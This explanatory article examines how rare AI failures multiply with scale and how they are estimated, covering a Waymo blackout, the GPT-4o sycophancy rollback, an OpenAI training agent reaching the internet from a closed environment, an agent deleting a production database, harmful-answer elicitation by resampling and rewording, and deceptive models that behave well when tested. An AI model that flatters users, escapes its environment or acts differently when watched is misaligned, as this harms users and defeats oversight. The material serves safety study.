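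Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm their decision first, a precaution left over from Waymo's early deployment. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

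Suppose, for illustration, that 300 cars each reach a dark signal every three minutes and ask for help at one signal in ten, which makes ten requests a minute in total. If the remote workers can answer only eight, the backlog grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes. The real backlog would grow more slowly because waiting cars don't reach new signals, but they do block traffic. In a smaller power cut that affects only 30 of the cars, the same workers get one request a minute and can keep up. Waymo says its procedure had worked well in smaller outages.

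The confirmation requests were a safety measure that worked as long as the cars needed help at different times. A test on a single car would not have revealed the problem. Waymo doesn't say how many cars stalled, so the 7,000 successful crossings don't give a failure rate. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and that hundreds of frozen cars could be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire.

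Waymo responded with a software update that gives every car information about regional power cuts. The cars run identical software, so one update quickly fixes the whole fleet, but a bad update can also reach every car.

For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It began rolling back the update on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and paying users were due to follow later that day.

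One cause was the weight training gave to users' "thumbs up" ratings. People often like flattery in the moment, so a model that flatters them can get better ratings while giving worse advice. Every user had the same default personality. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, though not all of them will have used the faulty version during those few days.

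The harm in most conversations was probably slight, but nobody has a reliable count of the serious cases. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, whereas there may be no record linking a bad decision to the chatbot that encouraged it. Developers can limit how many people are exposed by releasing an update to a small share of users first, though harms that are rare or slow to develop may still not appear until the full release.

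### What a second model can catch

Companies can have one model check another's work, hoping the two will make different mistakes. In 2025, Kim and co-authors compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike in models that shared a provider or architecture, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

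Correlation greatly weakens a check. If each model errs with probability e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

e² + ρ · e(1 − e)

Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time are both wrong 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, and 2.6% of the time if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. Suppose a company accepts an answer whenever the models agree. On questions with four options, it would wrongly accept about 0.08% of answers if the errors are independent. If ρ is 0.5 and the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of shared errors, it would wrongly accept about 1.6%, nearly 20 times as many.

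Some of the agreement in such tests may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer will then seem to share an error. Multiple-choice questions are also quite unlike decisions about deleting files. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents in a group, all running on the same model, failed together so often that multiplying their separate failure probabilities gave a wrong estimate of the group's reliability.

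How agents exchange information also affects how a fault spreads. If a checker sees only another agent's summary, it can't notice what the summary left out. A central coordinator can pass its mistake to every agent below it, and agents that all talk to one another may come to agree on something false. A better check uses either different evidence, such as the original records, or a fixed rule. For example, a rule that no program may delete a backup doesn't depend on any model's judgement, so it can't share a model's errors.

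### Time to harm and time to stop

People can prevent harm by stopping a system only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_halt < t_harm

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, decide to intervene and make the system stop. If damage instead builds up gradually, each minute saved on the left reduces it. The recent cases differ enormously in their timing:

| Incident | How quickly the problem developed | When people stopped or reversed it |
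|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | 9 seconds | Data recovered after about three days |
| OpenAI training agent | First successful query to an outside chatbot | About 2 hours and 40 minutes after that query |
| Waymo stoppage | Over an afternoon | Service suspended that evening |
| GPT-4o update | Over several days | Rollback began after three days |

*Waymo suspends service in San Francisco as robotaxis stall during blackout* (Ha, 2025) reports the evening suspension of Waymo's service. The training agent was a model at OpenAI that reached the internet from a supposedly closed environment on 20 September 2026. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and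 staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection was fairly quick, and more than 90% of the time between the first successful query and the shutdown passed after a person knew about the problem.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*, including a central system that tracks jobs running on its research computers and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that this system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop the output if the system goes down. If the system had worked this way in September, and the employee had ordered a halt on acknowledging the alert, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes, roughly a tenth of the actual time.

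The 35 seconds are only t_halt, so the September agent would still have had 15 minutes before anyone gave the order to stop. The system applies only to OpenAI's own research jobs, so it would not stop a customer's coding agent. Even 35 seconds is almost four times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, and stopping a model's output cannot undo a command that another computer has already carried out.

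For actions that finish in seconds, a safeguard has to work before they take effect, by blocking them, asking for confirmation or delaying them. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its delayed deletions to cover the kind of command the agent had used. A 48-hour delay would not have stopped the agent from mistakenly sending the command, but it would have given Crane time to cancel it.

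## How heavy use turns small failure rates into events

If each use of a model fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n uses in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

expected number of failures = np

For a model that fails once in a million uses, this gives:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
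|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If a network fails once in a million uses on average, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is only 63%, because some sets of a million uses contain several failures and others contain none. The chance of no failures is 37%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%. The expected number of failures is np, where n is the number of uses and p is the chance of failure per use. While np is well below one, doubling the use nearly doubles the chance of a failure. Once np is above about three, at least one failure is almost certain, and further use mainly adds to the number of failures.

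A developer can make a model safer per use and still see more failures if its use grows enough. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although crashes per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

### The same average in rare clusters

The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that uses fail independently, but copies of one model can fail together. A model with a million uses a day could average one failure a day because each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, or because a shared fault on one day in 1,000 makes one use in 1,000 fail, causing about 1,000 failures that day.

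Nearly every year has between 310 and 420 failures if they are independent. If they come from the shared fault, 69% of years have none, and the rest have about 1,000 or more. A 90-day pilot covering 90 million uses would record about 90 of the independent failures, but it would have a 91% chance of missing the shared fault.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gets through n independent trials without a failure. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

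(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a test of n prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For example, after 3,000 prompts without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to 4.6/n. If the test produces one failure, the 95% limit is 4.7/n.

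A clean test gives little assurance about use on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that evaluations may cover thousands of examples, while a released model may handle billions of queries a day. If the failure rate were just under one in 1,000, the limit set by a clean test of about 3,000 prompts, a billion queries would produce almost a million failures. At a billion queries a day, ruling out an average of more than one failure a day would take a clean test of three billion prompts. Even after a clean test of a million trials, the failure rate could be as high as three in a million, so a 95% chance of no failures is guaranteed only over the next 17,000 uses or so.

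The evidence is weaker still when a shared fault makes failures cluster on the same day. The pilot covered 90 million uses but lasted 90 days, so it shows only that days with such a fault are rarer than about one in 30.

### Road tests of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, a US research organisation, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. Driving in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

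Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its fatality rate. The uncertainty in a count of x failures is about √x, so estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. The table gives the miles needed at the same confidence level. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

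| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, from a clean test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Their results also mean that a safer car's failure rate is harder to measure, because there are fewer failures to count.

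Driverless cars have since covered the distances that seemed out of reach for measuring injury rates. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It published the figures in September and expressed them as crashes avoided for the first time, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). The counts below follow from those totals and Waymo's percentages.

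| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. For a count of three, the usual 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58. Waymo could show this with far fewer miles than those in the bottom row of Kalra and Paddock's table because a reduction of 80% or 95% is much easier to detect than one of 20%.

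Waymo says it still has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately, and counts them with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower. The national rate also includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in March 2026, driving 8.8 billion miles would take 42 years.

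Outside researchers have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. They had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 200 (Carrier Management, 2026).

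The results for single cities are less certain. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports crash rates that were 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, very close to Waymo's own figure. According to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, the method, which involved classifying crashes from written descriptions, can't keep up as fleets grow.

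All these calculations treat p as fixed. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock's work, adds that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Waymo adjusts for which parts of a city its cars drive in, but its cities get little snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo also combines miles from many software versions because each version alone would have too few. However, a new version may not be as safe as the old ones.

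How confident engineers can be in a car with a safe record also depends on what they knew beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message from a co-author of a later reanalysis, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Suppose a new car's fatality rate must be either a tenth of the human rate or double it. A run of 100 million miles without a death is about eight times as likely at the lower rate. An engineer who was 90% sure of the lower rate beforehand would now be 99% sure, but one who was 10% sure would be only 47% sure.

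### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Suppose one question in 1,000 always makes a model fail and the others never do. The average failure probability p is then one in 1,000. If a thousand users each ask a different, randomly chosen question, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If a single user asks one randomly chosen question a thousand times, the chance is 0.1%. When inputs repeat, the chance of at least one failure depends on how p varies between inputs as well as on its average.

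In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts using data on successes, but the mathematics applies to any event, including a failure. Earlier researchers had let Pythia, a family of small open language models, attempt 128 mathematics problems many times each. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts fell roughly as a power of k. This was puzzling because the chance of not solving a given problem in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt, and this falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on each problem separately.

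The explanation is that the problems had very different values of p. Let f(p) describe how common each value is. The share of tasks with no event after k tries is the average

S(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp

For large k, only values of p near zero contribute. If f(p) ≈ C · p^(b−1) there, for some constants C and b, then

S(k) ≈ C · ∫ e^(−kp) · p^(b−1) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for each b. After k tries, the tasks that remain are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the share of such tasks shrinks as k^(−b). The tasks most likely to produce an event drop out early, just as hard tasks fail early and leave a group of agents with a falling average hazard.

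Suppose 20% of tasks have had no event after 100 tries. If every task had the same p, the share with no event would fall to one in ten million after 1,000 tries. If p varies across tasks and b is 0.5, the share would be 6% after 1,000 tries and still 2% after 10,000. Heavy use on varied tasks can therefore keep exposing new weak spots long after it has exposed the common ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if f(p) has this shape near zero. They found the same pattern when attackers repeatedly tried to draw out harmful replies, except with one Llama 3 model. That model gave a harmful reply to every prompt within the attempts allowed, so it had no tail of resistant prompts.

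A power law can't continue forever in a finite set of tasks. Eventually only the most resistant task matters, and the decline becomes exponential again. If some tasks have a p of exactly zero, the curve levels off instead. A few thousand tries are too few to distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in a million, so Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the distribution of p that also accounts for the number of tasks with no successes. On simulated data, this estimated b with about a tenth of the error of fitting the power law directly. The method still assumes a shape for the distribution at values of p too small to measure.

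### The race between data and use

New kinds of input also keep arriving, and more training data reduces their share only slowly. When the missing mass falls as one over the square root of the number of training examples, N, the number of encounters with unseen kinds in U uses is proportional to

U · N^(−1/2)

If a model trained on a million examples has a missing mass of 5% and is used a million times a day, it receives 50,000 inputs of unseen kinds each day. If data and use both grow a hundredfold, the missing mass falls to 0.5%, but the model receives 500,000 such inputs a day. Keeping the number at 50,000 with that much use would take 10,000 times the original data.

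More generally, when frequencies follow a power law with exponent a, multiplying both data and use by g multiplies the encounters by g^(1/a):

| a | Encounters with unseen kinds, after 100 times more data and use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times more |
| 1.5 | 22 times more |
| 1.24 | 41 times more |
| 1.1 | 66 times more |

A model that handles unseen kinds better can offset the increase. In the example, its failure rate on them would have to be a tenth as high to keep the number of failures level.

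Developers can also train models on the inputs they receive in use. If a model could learn from every input immediately, each kind of input would be new only once, and the total number of first encounters over N uses would grow as N^(1/a). With a = 2, a hundred times as much use would still bring ten times as many first encounters. In practice, developers update models in batches, so a new kind of input can cause failures in many copies of a model before the next update.

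### Limits per demand and per hour

Engineers faced the same problem of use long before neural networks. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets four safety integrity levels and two kinds of limit. Intertek (2026) reproduces them:

| Level | Rarely used: dangerous failures per demand | Constantly used: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
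| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. An emergency valve that jams in March does no harm until the pressure rises in October, and a routine test in June may find the fault first. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the important measure for such a function is the chance that it is out of order when a demand comes. A railway signal works all the time, so a dangerous failure may lead directly to an accident, and engineers need to know how often such failures happen.

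For a rarely used function, the two measures are related by

hazardous events per year = demands per year × chance of failure per demand

as the standards body's own guidance, reprinted in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, sets out in a rearranged form. The standard draws the line at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, or nearly 10⁴, so at that point the two columns describe almost the same number of dangerous events.

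As demands become more frequent, a fixed limit on failures per demand allows more accidents. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a gas plant valve that must open when pressure rises and has a mechanical backup. With two demands a year, the valve is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 200. With 20 demands a year, the same hourly limit allows only one failure in 2,000 demands, which raises the required safety integrity level from 2 to 3.

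The vision system in Lohn's comparison processes 36,000 images an hour. If every error were dangerous, even level 1 would allow only about three errors in ten billion images. Proving that one machine meets the looser end of level 4 would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

A limit on one machine's hourly failure rate also does not specify how many machines there are or whether they fail together. IEC (2010) includes a method for estimating the effect of common causes, but the method covers hardware, not the parameters that copies of a network share.

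### Rates from a chatbot with 800 million users

For a chatbot, the number of bad events depends on two probabilities that are easy to confuse:

mishandled cases = users × share who bring a sensitive situation × chance that the model mishandles it

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often such conversations occur. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these rates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

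| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. These numbers don't count the model's failures, since a person in distress may write to ChatGPT and get a good answer.

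OpenAI measured mishandling separately, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each category. An automated grader found that an updated GPT-5 broke OpenAI's guidelines in 8% of the mental health conversations (down from 73% for the previous version), 9% of those about self-harm and suicide (down from 23%), and 3% of those about emotional dependence (down from 50%). OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to provoke bad answers, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so multiplying 1.2 million people by 9% would not give the number of failures a week.

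For real conversations, OpenAI reported only how much the failure rate fell, which it estimated at 65% for the first two categories and about 80% for emotional dependence. Without the starting rate, outsiders can't calculate the number of failures. If the model had mishandled 1% of the 1.2 million suicide-related cases, a 65% reduction would have cut failures from 12,000 to 4,200 a week. If it had mishandled 10%, 42,000 a week would remain.

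Even the shares of users are uncertain, because rare cases are hard to count. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. If 0.15% of users are real cases, the detector flags about 0.23% of users, and more than 40% of those flags are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. Judging the replies is also hard, since the clinicians it consulted agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

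Counting failures by message also misses those that are only visible across many messages. In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI notes that signs of danger can be subtle and spread over many ordinary-looking messages. A model could answer each one acceptably and still miss that the user was in trouble.

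## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe

If a model gives 10,000 test answers without a failure, a developer can be fairly sure that its failure probability is below about three in 10,000, but cannot tell whether it is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. At ten million answers a day, one in 100,000 would mean 100 failures a day, while one in a trillion would mean about one failure every 270 years.

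Plain sampling estimates p as the share of N answers that fail. The standard deviation of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN)

When the failure probability p is one in a million, estimating it to within about 10% takes 100 million answers, and a person or program has to judge each one. Researchers have tried to use fewer answers, either by making failures common and correcting the estimate to account for that, or by calculating the probability from the network's parameters.

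### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by sampling from a process that makes the event common and reweighting the results. Suppose a model gives answer x with probability P(x), and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Let Q(x) be the probability that an altered model gives the same answer. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing, so

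p = Σ P(x) · h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x)

The last sum is an average over the altered model's answers. We can therefore sample k answers from the altered model and compute

estimate of p = (1/k) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

The weights are easy to compute for a language model because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer, each given the words before it, gives the probability of the whole answer.

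Suppose the original model has only two possible answers, and gives the harmful one with probability p = 0.0001. The altered model gives it with probability q. Each harmful sample counts as p/q and each harmless one as zero, so the estimate averages q · (p/q) = p. It is unbiased, meaning right on average, for any q above zero. But its standard deviation, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − q)/(qk)), which depends heavily on q:

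| Altered model's chance of the harmful answer (q) | Weight of a harmful sample | Samples needed for an error of about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 (same as the original) | 1 | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 100 million |

In the last row, the variance is very large. A batch of 100 samples almost always contains no harmful answer and gives an estimate of zero. About one batch in 10,000 contains one, and the estimate is then 100%. The estimates average to the correct value over many batches, but no single estimate is close to it.

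An altered model can unintentionally make some harmful answers common and others rarer. Suppose the original model gives harmful answer A with probability 0.00001 and harmful answer B with probability 0.00009, while the altered model gives A half the time and B once in a million. A batch of 500 samples from the altered model will almost certainly miss B and give a steady estimate of about 0.00001 for the original's total probability of a harmful answer. That estimate is ten times too low, and nothing in the samples would reveal the error.

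### Harmful answers that ordinary tests miss

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to language models with safety training. They first measured how much an ordinary test misses, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, without any special wording to get around the safety training. For each request, they collected one answer in which the model always chose its most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer.

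| Model | One answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is an increase from about five requests to about 232. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

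The figures for 10,000 samples may be somewhat too high, because the judge had 10,000 chances per request to wrongly flag a harmless answer. If it did so for one harmless answer in 100,000, it would flag about 10% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. But it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so these errors are unlikely to explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

Angell and colleagues then estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer to it is harmful. Their altered model was a copy of the original whose internal activity they shifted to make harmful answers more likely. A larger shift produces more harmful answers, but the answers become less like the original's and the weights become more uneven. This problem is worse for longer answers. If the altered model is just 5% more likely than the original to choose each word of a 200-word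 answer, that answer's weight is about 0.00006. So they used a tenth of the requests to search for the version of the altered model that gave the steadiest estimates.

The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This saving is much smaller than in the two-outcome example, where every harmful answer has the same weight. On questions likely to draw out flattery or invented facts, the method did at least as well as plain sampling, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

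These comparisons cover only requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained a harmful answer. Plain sampling cannot check the much smaller estimates, such as one of five in a trillion. Those estimates could be far below the true rates if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does give. Even plain sampling is imprecise for rare answers, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%.

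An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the probability for another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the riskiest rewording it was 19%. If the other 24 rewordings were as safe as the original, the average over all 25 would be about 0.8%, roughly 8,000 times the original estimate. Plain sampling on the riskiest rewordings gave similar results, so these jumps are not just errors in the weights. Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to forecast the riskiest of many unseen requests.

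The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. It estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, so it would miss any harm a capable model might do that the judge doesn't recognise. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. In a long conversation, the weights from every turn multiply together, so they would be harder to keep even.

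### Finding rare text by rewriting it

Rare answers can also become common without an altered model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique that physicists and chemists use to study unusual behaviour in molecules. They give each text x a score φ(x) for the property of interest and tilt the model's distribution towards high scores:

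P_λ(x) = P(x) · e^(λφ(x)) / Z(λ)

Here λ sets the strength of the tilt, and Z(λ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the original scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about one text in a billion would score more than six points above the average, but tilting with λ = 6 would raise that share to half.

Whole texts cannot be sampled directly from the tilted distribution, so Dorman and colleagues start with one text, cut it at some point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new text by a rule that depends on the scores. After enough repetitions, texts appear with the frequencies of the tilted distribution. They do this for several values of λ and combine the samples to estimate the unknown constants Z(λ) and the original probabilities.

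They test a very small model, TinyStories-8M, which was trained on simple children's stories. They estimate how often it writes text that a standard readability formula scores as very hard to read. A developer can then inspect the rare texts to see what they have in common, as well as estimate how often they occur.

The samples carry less information than the same number of independent samples would, because each new text often shares its beginning with the last one. The method also works best with a graded score. A judge that only labels texts "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't show which harmless text is closest to being harmful. Dorman and colleagues suggest tilting towards a related score that is easier to compute when the real one is hard to compute, and this could help with harm too. But Angell and colleagues point out that readability in a children's story model is quite different from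 rare safety failures.

### Rare inputs and extrapolation

The elicitation probability of a request depends on random variation in the model's answers. Other failures depend on the input. For example, a model might fail every time it receives a particular odd string of characters. Wu and Hilton (2025) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied failures that depend on the input in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always output the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). For eight types of random input, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words, they estimated how often the model would output a particular token.

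To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would hardly ever produce any of these tokens.

Researchers compared two forms of importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling draws inputs more often if they are expected to raise the target token's score. One form treats each position in the input separately, and the other accounts for how the tokens work together. Activation extrapolation uses the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate its behavior on rare ones.

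The better version of activation extrapolation splits the activity in the last layer into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and treats them as independent. Suppose each part is unusually large on one input in 1,000, and the target token appears only when both are. A sample of 65,536 inputs has about 66 large values of a and 66 large values of b, but probably no input with both. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion artificial samples, of which about 66 × 66 produce the token. That is about one in a million, which is correct if a and b really are independent.

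Both forms of importance sampling outperformed activation extrapolation, and the better version of activation extrapolation outperformed plain sampling. A simpler version of activation extrapolation, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The form of importance sampling that treats positions separately worked better in the smaller models, while the form that looks at tokens together worked better in the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

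Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which is sensible for safety. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. But before scoring, each method's estimates were corrected with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities were known. A developer with a new and very rare failure would have no such probabilities. The experiment also covers only single tokens, which a developer could block, and inputs whose tokens are chosen independently.

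Wu and Hilton still think that methods that don't search for failing inputs could prove useful. For example, a network might compute SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular string is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would almost certainly estimate that string's probability as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives about one in 2²⁵⁶.

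### What adversarial training misses

The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for failing inputs and the model is then trained on them. According to Wu and Hilton, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate of its failures is essentially the same as adversarial training. Both methods train the model on failing inputs found by a search, so there is nothing to train on if the search finds none.

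The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that this leaves several gaps. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered. Attackers may put more resources into the search than the red team did, as attackers of Go programs could after nine rounds of adversarial training. A sufficiently capable model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

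A red team can miss a problem even when it tests the right kind of input, for example if only one in 100 million of its inputs causes a failure. ARC proposes treating the red team's procedure as a distribution of inputs and estimating the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from it, even if the red team has found no failures.

Estimating these probabilities could matter most for a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training so that it can do harm later. Even if such a model is very good at recognising tests, it will probably make an occasional mistake, though a red team might never see one. A harmless model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident, because doing so would take a complicated series of actions, so even a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish the two.

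### Estimating from a network's structure

ARC wants to calculate such probabilities from the structure of a network, without finding an input that makes it fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

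10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a single case. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million inputs to see each condition about once, and about 300 million to estimate each probability to within about 10%.

The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If one cause produces all three together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A model that deliberately planned a catastrophe might be such a cause. The method therefore needs an explanation of how the network produces the conditions. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read this explanation, which could be as large as the network itself and written in a formal language for another algorithm to use.

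ARC's conjecture about how well this can work is the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, it says, there is an estimator that can do at least as well as plain sampling in about the same time, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. If sampling uses N runs, the estimator must satisfy

average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ (1/N) · average variance of a single run

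The test averages over randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation could pass a test on a single question just by containing the answer. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters.

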